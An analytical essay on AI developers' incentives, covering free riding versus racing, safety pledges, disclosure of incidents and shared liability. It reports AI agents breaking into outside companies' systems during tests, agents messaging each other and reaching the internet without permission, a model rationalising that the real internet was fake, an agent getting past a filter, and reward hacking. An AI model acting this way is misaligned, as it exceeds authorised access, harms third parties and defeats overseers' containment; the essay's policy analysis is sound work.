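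Members of these groups disagree about how much there is to fear from AI. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. By the end of that month, Nvidia had supported SAFE and signed the accord. It may have joined to stay on good terms with the White House and the other companies, most of which buy its chips, or because it worries about ordinary security failures rather than extinction.

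The bodies' work is a better guide to their purpose than executives' statements about them. Developers have done more together to protect their reputation with governments than any other reputation they share. The Forum works mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, which worry governments more than they worry a hospital choosing an agent. If developers were mainly trying to keep their customers' trust, they would probably have created a safety label that buyers could recognise and tests of the failures that buyers fear, such as lost records or leaked data. A hospital that knew Alder belonged to the Forum would still know very little about whether Alder's agent was safe to use with patients' records.

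## Do AI developers free-ride on each other's caution?

No joint body can yet punish a careless AI developer, so each developer can leave expensive precautions to its rivals. Developers differ widely in how much they do for safety, and four of the largest have weakened promises to stop when their models become dangerous. But the record looks more like racing, where a company takes less care because it fears falling behind, than like free riding. Some developers have also taken expensive precautions before anyone else did.

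### How to tell free riding from racing

Suppose Birch starts testing its models for two extra months before release. If Alder is racing, it can also test for longer, because Birch is less likely to overtake it. If Alder is free riding, it tests as much as before or even less, since Birch's tests are raising public trust in AI. Now suppose Birch drops the tests. A racing Alder drops its own to keep up, but a free-riding Alder has no new reason to cut its testing.

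Racers and free riders also cut different precautions. A racer cuts the ones that take time, such as long tests before release, but can keep those that only cost money. A free rider cuts the ones that mostly benefit others, such as reporting near misses or paying for research that anyone can use, even when these don't delay its next model. A developer far ahead of its rivals has little reason to race but can still free ride.

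A developer that is racing but would prefer everyone to slow down mainly needs proof that its rivals are slowing down too. That proof won't change the behavior of a free rider, which does best when it is careless and everyone else is careful. A free rider will change only if carelessness hurts it, for example through fines, higher insurance premiums or the loss of customers who can see its record.

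Some free riding is harmless. Askell and colleagues point out that a company entering a market late can learn from the leader's research. If Alder copies a safeguard that Birch has published, Alder makes its models safer without paying for the research.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, show how the five conditions listed in the first section affect a company's choice. Let a be what the company gets if it and its rival both take care, b what it gets if it alone takes care, c what it gets if only the rival does, and d what it gets if neither does. If the company thinks its rival will take care with probability p, it takes care itself when

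pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The five conditions are high p (trust), high a, high b, low c and low d. A shared reputation mainly lowers d, which Askell and colleagues call "shared downside".

Suppose Alder, an AI developer, is deciding whether to hold back a model for six weeks, and its rival Birch faces the same choice. In this invented example, Alder gains 10 if both wait, loses 6 if only Alder waits, gains 8 if only Birch waits, and gets 0 if neither does. Alder then waits only if it is more than 75% sure that Birch will. If a shared reputation means Alder loses 4 when neither waits, that threshold falls to 50%. But if Alder gains 12 instead of 8 when only Birch waits, it won't wait even if it is certain that Birch will.

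Shared downside was the condition that developers came closest to meeting in 2026. Their models' breaches had alarmed governments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Another serious failure could well bring stricter laws for all developers.

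However, being careful alone put a developer at a disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. Developers also had more and more to gain from exploiting a careful rival, because models increasingly help to build their successors, so a small lead can grow.

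The developers' own safety policies show that trust was low. The gain from mutual caution is harder to judge. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But much of that benefit would go to the public, and a company that thinks only of profit will undervalue it.

### Who kept the promises of 2023?

If developers free ride, some should do much less than they promised while others do most of the work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. It divided the commitments into 30 items, such as testing by outsiders or rewards for people who report flaws. A company scored one point for each item if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had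 kept that promise.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60%, and every other company scored lower than all six. Membership probably raised their scores a little, because two of the 30 items, together worth less than 7 percentage points, concern having a forum for sharing information and using it to share information about risks.

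This pattern fits Olson's theory that the members with the most at stake will carry more than their share of a group's burden. It could also arise because the largest developers publish more about everything they do, and because some of the commitments made little sense for companies that barely train their own models. Wang and colleagues also note that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it.

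Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged only 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Secrecy probably explains much of this result. Developers have strong selfish reasons to guard these files, since a thief could copy an expensive product, so free riding is unlikely here. They also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard them. Meta was one of the companies that scored zero, but at that time it let anyone download its main models.

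### From C+ to F

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Seven experts grade the developers in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 out of 4 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral all got an F, with xAI scoring 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

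A customer who can't tell these companies apart gives xAI some of the trust that Anthropic's work has earned. This lets xAI free ride, but low grades don't show that it has done so. The three developers with the best grades are also among the leaders in capability, while those with an F have mostly been trying to catch up. A company that is behind may skip precautions because it is racing, has less money, or has managers who don't believe in the dangers. The index's reviewers accuse Mistral's leaders of playing down the risks, and a company that thinks a precaution is pointless isn't relying on its rivals to take it.

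The grades also measure practices more than results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises independent tests of model behaviour that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, so the same developer can look careful or careless depending on the model and the test.

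The index could reduce free riding. The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies' practices easy to compare will create "reputational pressure" on them to improve. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so if there was pressure, it didn't work on every company.

### Promises that depend on rivals

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some of them made their caution depend on what competitors do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase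 the chance of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and made a pause depend on having a significant lead. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark sees this as a collective action problem and proposes a government-supervised industry body similar to FINRA.

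These clauses describe a collective action problem, but the problem is racing rather than free riding. A free rider takes less care when its rivals are careful. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival is careless, and Anthropic's applies when a rival is close in the race. Each company reserved the right to do less because others were doing less, so the remedy is to assure each of them that the others will hold back.

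The clauses are still dangerous for everyone else. One reckless developer could give two careful ones a reason to lower their standards, and each company decides for itself whether its conditions are met. In 2018, OpenAI made the opposite kind of conditional promise. As Askell and colleagues recount, it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and help it instead.

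### Were the pauses of 2026 caution?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, four weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In September, after an agent got past a filter during training, OpenAI said it would stop training and running its most capable models with access to tools until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

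OpenAI's first pause could have been an attempt to repair its reputation, since it followed the year's most famous breach. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI found the fault itself and customers would not have known about it. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November (Zvi, *AI #195*), so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned.

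None of these steps is good evidence against free riding, because even a free rider takes precautions that it expects will save it more than they cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra had broken into a hospital's computers in October, OpenAI itself would have faced lawsuits and angry governments, so dD in the earlier formula may have been larger than c. A precaution counts against free riding only if it costs the developer more than the developer expects to save itself, and outsiders rarely know either amount.

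Some restraint wasn't voluntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government asked it to, and that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The example of embedded evaluators is more informative. On 12 September, Anthropic promised permanent access to outside evaluators, who would work inside the company much like employees and check whether it followed its own safety rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and said his company would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was right, but *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express) quotes no similar pledge from Musk.

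OpenAI offered to take on the same burden as Anthropic to reassure the public, whereas a free rider would have left that to Anthropic. But both companies also had reputations to repair. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic had disclosed another hacking incident the week before, and that one of its researchers had just resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The evaluators may also see less than the companies promised. The blogger Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither developer is giving them full employee-like access, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

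Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is the best evidence of caution that goes beyond immediate self-interest. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company first wanted better security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other staff were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

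The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from its share sale and could afford to wait. It announced the delay on 30 November, four weeks after the congressional election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the election gave the Democrats control of both houses and seemed to give lawmakers a mandate to act on AI. Amodei used the same essay to propose a law, and a company that already follows its own proposal is in a better position to influence the rules. Anthropic could have made the same decision out of caution or political calculation.

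### Amodei's case for slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause would have been useless in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. He thinks researchers could make good use of the extra time now, because today's models do reveal this. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. He asks every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them".

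Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers first admit embedded evaluators, which gives rivals some way to know whether a promise to slow down is real. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments such as China's. If developers slow down together, he argues, they gain time for safety without giving up their commercial advantage.

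This plan for ending a race assumes that most developers would slow down if they knew the others would. Anthropic's own conduct is consistent with that assumption. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, four to six times as long as the delay Anthropic accepts alone. A critic could reply that the longer delay is easy to offer because it depends on a law that hasn't been passed.

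In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that a careful company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. In that case, caution brings Anthropic better staff, and a rival that leaves caution to others loses them. But this works only because recruits can tell developers apart, so it depends more on each company's own reputation than on a shared one. Zvi doubts some of the evidence, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to build powerful AI while trying to make it safer.

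By late November, Amodei had concluded that example wasn't enough and that only a law could make most companies comply.

### Those who see no need to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg thinks developers' own incentives already keep them to a safe pace. In September he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, the news outlet ETV Bharat reported. If he is right, a coordinated slowdown would postpone useful products for little benefit.

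His example suggests that self-interest can be enough to make a developer delay a release. But a self-interested developer doesn't count the losses of other developers and the public, as Alder didn't when it skipped its tests. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weaker for disasters that would hurt everyone than for accidents that mostly hurt the developer at fault.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different idea, which was to set flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Some critics want much more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects even a full pause, because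 he thinks authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### The missing comparison

To show that a developer free rides, a researcher would need to know how careful it would be if its rivals were careless, or if the public judged it entirely on its own record. Neither situation exists, and, as with the sales figures, there is no unaffected group of developers to use for comparison. Wang and colleagues face a similar problem because nobody knows what the 16 companies would have done without making commitments. They suggest that companies report what they changed because of their commitments.

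Comparing different precautions within the same company avoids some of this difficulty. A free rider should do worst on precautions that mostly benefit others. The AI Safety Index grades companies in six areas, and their marks are lowest for preventing a catastrophe for humanity, where none gets better than a C−. Free riding would produce this pattern, because a company that prevented such a catastrophe would get only a tiny share of the benefit. But preventing it is also the hardest of the six tasks, and nobody yet knows how to do it well. The institute is also a demanding judge, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause.

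The White House accord may soon offer a better test of free riding. If it produces common minimum standards at the end of January 2027, some developers will already exceed them. A free rider among them would be tempted to drop to the minimum, since the standards would reassure the public anyway. A developer that had been cutting corners only to keep up could do more without falling behind, because its least careful rivals would have to spend time on safety too.

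## Who takes the blame after an AI incident, and who has reason to disclose it?

After an accident, a developer must decide whether to disclose it and what to blame. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted part of the blame for their models' break-ins in 2026, Meta blamed a contractor, and Google saw no need to announce its case. The first disclosures helped other developers discover the same fault, but the companies that made them also faced demands from politicians and prosecutors, which gives the next developer a reason to keep quiet.

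### Whose fault was it?

OpenAI gave more than one explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack unprecedented but expected such incidents to become more common as models got better at hacking. OpenAI's August technical report was more critical of the company. Its agents had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another firm's software. OpenAI could have blamed mostly that flaw, but it also described warnings that its staff had missed and a model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Greg Otto writes in CyberScoop that OpenAI saw the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI added that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry".

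Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the company's breaches to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the start-up that ran the tests. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. It admitted that both companies could have checked the connections and watched the logs more closely, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With that wording, Anthropic accepted the work of repair but not quite all of the blame. It also considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

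A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the breach was similar to those at other companies, according to a CNN report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI (2026) gave the same cause for a separate break-in during Irregular's tests. Google emphasised its model's good behaviour. A Google vice-president said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases, and the company saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

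Irregular accepted most of the blame for the break-ins during its tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed them to human error and time pressure. He said the fix was simple and took less than a day. He also said the models had not subverted any safeguards, a conclusion that suits the four developers, who are his customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stopped giving models any internet access until it had a better way to contain them.

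Outsiders can't check much of this account. Irregular outlined its countermeasures in a blog post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and promised a white paper on safer testing. But a critic named Woodward told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the post gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the corrections. He concluded that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

### What each explanation does

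Suppose Alder and Birch both sell AI agents to hospitals, and Alder's agent overwrites allergy records after Alder skipped a test. If Alder admits that it skipped the test, hospitals have a reason to leave Alder but no new reason to leave Birch. If Alder blames the technology instead, Birch's hospitals would worry too, and Alder's would have less reason to switch to Birch. A firm at fault is therefore tempted to blame the technology.

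Blaming a contractor moves part of the loss to a company that most customers have never heard of. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular had about 35 employees and a valuation of $450 million. A company that small would find it harder to pay for a large accident than to take the blame for it. It can also be blamed for things it didn't do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation OpenAI was running itself, but The Irish Times connected Irregular with the attack, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) said that all the incidents revealed by then involved Irregular's test environment.

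A contractor that works for several developers also gives outsiders a reason to suspect all of its customers. ITPro pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer before Google had confirmed anything. If the hospitals learn that a contractor's faulty database software caused Alder's accident, they will ask whether Birch uses the same software. The explanation helps Birch if it uses different software.

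The contractor's mistake doesn't explain everything the models did. An open connection let Claude Opus 4.7 reach a real company's system, but in all four runs of one of Anthropic's tests, the model recognised that the system was real and continued its attack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was fake. Anthropic said that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wanted and that it would do more training.

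The cases also do not show that every frontier model will escape from a well-built test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Cases at Meta and Google followed, but they all came from Irregular's tests, as did Anthropic's three cases and one of OpenAI's. These cases are better evidence of what models do when someone leaves a test environment open than of how often they break out of a secure one.

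### What rivals said about one another

Anthropic made the clearest attempt to distance itself. It praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four differences between the companies' incidents. Anthropic said it had found its own by reviewing old tests. Its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. It thought the main failure was operational, and its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

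These differences were real, but they distinguished the incidents more than the companies. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed the break-in during Irregular's tests, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website, as in one of Anthropic's cases. OpenAI's model had also used an open connection and a basic weakness. The disclosure showed that OpenAI's models could cause the same kind of incident as Anthropic's, contrary to what a customer might have concluded from Anthropic's list.

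The experiments on denials described earlier found that claiming to be different can backfire when nobody suspects a company. Anthropic ran less risk of this because it admitted three breaches in the same post.

The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test. OpenAI reported that only two involved its own model and that the other 17 came from "another lab", which it didn't name. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic disclosed in October that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in a test the institute ran that summer, so the other lab was probably Anthropic.

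Meta gained more by resembling its competitors than by distancing itself from them, since a third case of the same problem looked less alarming than a new one. Willison introduced Meta's case with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Google's claim that Gemini had stopped itself set Google apart from the others in at least some coverage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Claude, unlike Gemini, had not stopped, although one of Anthropic's three models had.

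Others in the industry asked OpenAI for information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript of the attack. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said that "the entire industry" should prepare for more such incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive told The Record that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

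A developer has good reason not to attack a rival over an incident when its own models may have done the same thing. Some developers may still privately think they are better than their rivals. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi has the impression that many people at Anthropic expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than other laboratories.

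### Why a developer might stay silent

Suppose Alder finds that its agent once changed a patient's record without permission, and fixes the fault before anyone is hurt. Announcing this would cost Alder $50 million in lost contracts. It would save the other four developers $20 million each, or $80 million in total, by helping them find the same fault. The industry would be $30 million better off, but Alder would bear the whole loss and learn nothing, because it has already fixed its own fault.

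Alder may still disclose the fault if it expects to be found out. Suppose exposure by a journalist would cost it $200 million, because it would look dishonest as well as careless. Alder then does better to announce the fault if the chance of exposure is above 25%. One disclosure can also lead to others. Once another developer has admitted something similar, an announcement might cost Alder only $20 million, and it would do better to announce if the chance of exposure were above 10%.

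A shared reputation complicates this, because Alder's announcement may also frighten its rivals' customers. If the announcement costs each rival $30 million in lost business and saves each $20 million in repairs, all four would rather Alder said nothing in public but warned them privately. Developers can therefore have a common interest in telling each other about failures and keeping them secret from everyone else.

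### What the dates show

| Incident | Who noticed it first | When the developer knew | When victims were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's breaches, from April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's breach in Irregular's tests | Irregular | 29 July | Date not given | 4 August |
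| OpenAI's events in the UK institute's tests, from 25 July | The institute, on 28 July | 3 August | Date not given | 4 August |
| Meta's breach in Irregular's tests | Irregular | Late July | Date not given | 5 August |
| Google's breaches, in May | Irregular | Late July | Date not given | 18 September |

None of the four developers disclosed any of these incidents before 21 July, although some had happened in April and May. The main reason seems to be that the developers hadn't noticed them. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest breach, then a week to publish it. The two victims it had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the activity either.

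OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection. This isn't strong evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept the consequences of disclosure, because it had little chance of keeping the secret. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

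According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face learned who was behind the intrusion roughly ten days after it happened. OpenAI's own timeline suggests that the company was slow to understand what was happening, rather than hiding what it knew. In May, its staff saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the server offline after it broke down on 4 July, but resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The first of the events that led to the attack happened the next day.

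Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of a company accepting harm to its reputation. Anthropic found breaches that the victims had missed, and it could have told them privately. But it looked for the breaches only after OpenAI's announcement, and it may have expected Irregular, the victims or a journalist to reveal them eventually. It could also hope to get credit for looking.

Google's behavior was closer to the invented example. It notified the three companies whose systems Gemini had broken into, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it also notified the authorities. But it said nothing in public for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal asked. For the six weeks after Meta's breach became public, Google looked like the only one of the four developers whose models hadn't broken into anyone's computers. A customer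 choosing a supplier in August could have preferred Google for that reason.

Google's reason was that its safeguards had worked and nobody had suffered damage. By early August, other developers also had less to learn from Google's case because they already knew about the faulty tests, but customers comparing developers could still learn a lot from it.

### Why the disclosures came together

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all revealed incidents within 15 days of OpenAI's first announcement. One explanation is that each disclosure led to the next. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 old test runs. Anthropic found the faulty connection and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later and the other affected developers at about the same time. A developer that stays silent withholds this kind of information from its competitors, and in this case it reached three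 of them within days.

Another explanation is that developers felt safer admitting a failure once others had done so. The dates fit both explanations, because a developer that had just learned of a breach and one that had been waiting for others to go first would both have spoken in early August. Google's silence suggests that other developers' admissions provided limited reassurance, since Google made no admission even just after Meta's, when doing so would probably have caused it the least harm.

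The likelihood of exposure explains more about why developers disclose incidents. The Information broke the story about Meta, and Australia's prime minister revealed the breach of the health statistics website. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, Transluce's researchers reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack another American government website. Developers now have to take into account that researchers can recognise their agents from the traces they leave.

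The companies that disclosed early faced consequences for it. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to ask OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that both companies pause development. The letter and the subpoena may reflect how serious the Hugging Face attack was, so OpenAI might have received them even if it had said less.

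### Reporting in confidence

Aviation has a way to learn from mistakes without punishing the people who report them. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration does, but it generally can't use the reports against the people who sent them. It also waives the penalty for an accidental breach of its rules if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the agency has found in violation in the previous five years.

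OpenAI's warnings in May and June were like near misses in aviation. If it had shared them, other developers that let agents install software through an internal server could have checked their own servers. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the agents' messages meant, and a company can't report a problem its managers don't recognise. The aviation system partly avoids this because individuals file the reports. Under a similar system, an engineer who saw the messages in May could have reported them without waiting for an executive to decide that they mattered, though she would need protection from her employer as well as from the government.

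On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation when he proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, countries would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wanted to begin with a few willing participants rather than build a new international institution.

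Wong also pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models see failures and near misses too. Reports from users would reduce underreporting, because a hospital that catches Alder's agent changing a record has less to lose by reporting it than Alder does. But hospitals wouldn't have seen the break-ins of 2026, which happened in training and testing. The pilot would need reports from developers and their contractors to cover such cases, and Wong's proposal doesn't settle what would persuade them to take part.

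### Does confidentiality protect the careless?

A developer with many near misses could report them all confidentially, learn from other developers' reports, and keep telling hospitals that its agents are safe. Customers would find it even harder to tell that developer from a careful competitor. The same objection applies to the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, which emphasizes learning over blame.

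A careless developer can protect itself just as well by staying silent, though, and then nobody learns from the incident. Confidentiality does harm mainly when it covers incidents that would otherwise have become public. A sensible rule would keep near misses confidential but require developers to announce any break-in at an outside organisation, even if it caused no damage. Under that rule, OpenAI could have reported the warnings of May and June privately, but Google would have had to disclose its breaches in the summer. The body receiving confidential reports should also be able to act against a developer that repeats the same mistake, much as aviation regulators deny their waiver to recent offenders.

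Removing names from reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which developer a report described, as with OpenAI's unnamed "another lab". Developers might therefore report less than pilots do, or leave out the details that make a report useful.

### Making reports compulsory

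A legal duty to report incidents would keep honest developers from being the only ones who disclose them. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes incident reporting and independent audits. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz), the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide problems if they expect a report to bring automatic punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares disclosure to product recalls, where companies often know about defects that outsiders can't see. He thinks companies need both encouragement to disclose and credible consequences if they don't.

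The consequences have to be large when concealment is easy. In the example where announcing the fault costs Alder $50 million, suppose Alder puts the chance of exposure at 10%. Exposure would cost it $200 million even without a fine, so hiding the fault has an expected cost of only $20 million. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $300 million before Alder did better by reporting. If inspections raised the chance of exposure to 20%, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough.

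The law would also have to define what counts as an incident. If developers had to report only serious damage, Google could lawfully have stayed silent. If they had to report every time an agent exceeded its instructions, they might bury the important cases under thousands of trivial ones. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is a clearer test than damage, because a developer can establish that it happened without estimating how serious it was.

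Contractors should have the same legal duty to inform a regulator. Irregular was the first to know that several developers had the same problem, and it had already told Google. But Mercer (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, that the company wouldn't say whether the fault had affected any others. A contractor that depends on a few large customers has a strong reason to keep their secrets, and a legal duty would give it an excuse to disclose them to the regulator.

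## What would give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety?

A shared reputation gives Birch only an uncertain reason to care how Alder tests its models, because an accident at Alder might send Birch new customers. A law could strengthen that reason by charging developers for damage their rivals cause, or by making them buy disaster insurance from a company they own together. An industry body with legal powers could punish careless developers. Audits and ratings would instead help customers tell developers apart, which would reward careful developers but leave them with less reason to worry about the others.

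### Paying for a rival's disaster

Some AI accidents could cost more than any developer can pay. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Gil Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. The damages it can't pay are its residual liability, which normally falls on the victims.

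Gil Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay the claims against it, the other frontier developers pay them. He borrows the idea from the guaranty associations of US states, through which insurance companies cover claims against a bankrupt member. Riskier developers would pay more. A formula would estimate each one's risk from factors such as how much computing power it uses, how large its models are and how much it earns from AI.

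Suppose a disaster at Alder causes $100 billion of damage and Alder can pay only $40 billion. The other four developers owe the remaining $60 billion, in proportion to their risk scores. Before the disaster, Alder could have run tests that cut its chance of happening by half a percentage point. The last column gives what each rival would expect to save if Alder ran them. (All the figures are invented.)

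| | Risk score | Share of the $60 billion | Expected saving from Alder's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 10 | $6 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Cedar | 20 | $12 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Dogwood | 30 | $18 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Elm | 40 | $24 billion | $0.12 billion |

The tests are worth $0.2 billion to Alder, which is half a percent of the $40 billion it could lose. If they cost $0.3 billion, Alder skips them, and its rivals have no reason to object unless they share liability or fear for their own reputations. Under shared liability, the tests would save the rivals $0.3 billion in total, and they would need to pay Alder only a little over $0.1 billion to run them. Elm would come out ahead even if it paid that alone. The other three would be free riding on Elm, but Alder would run the tests.

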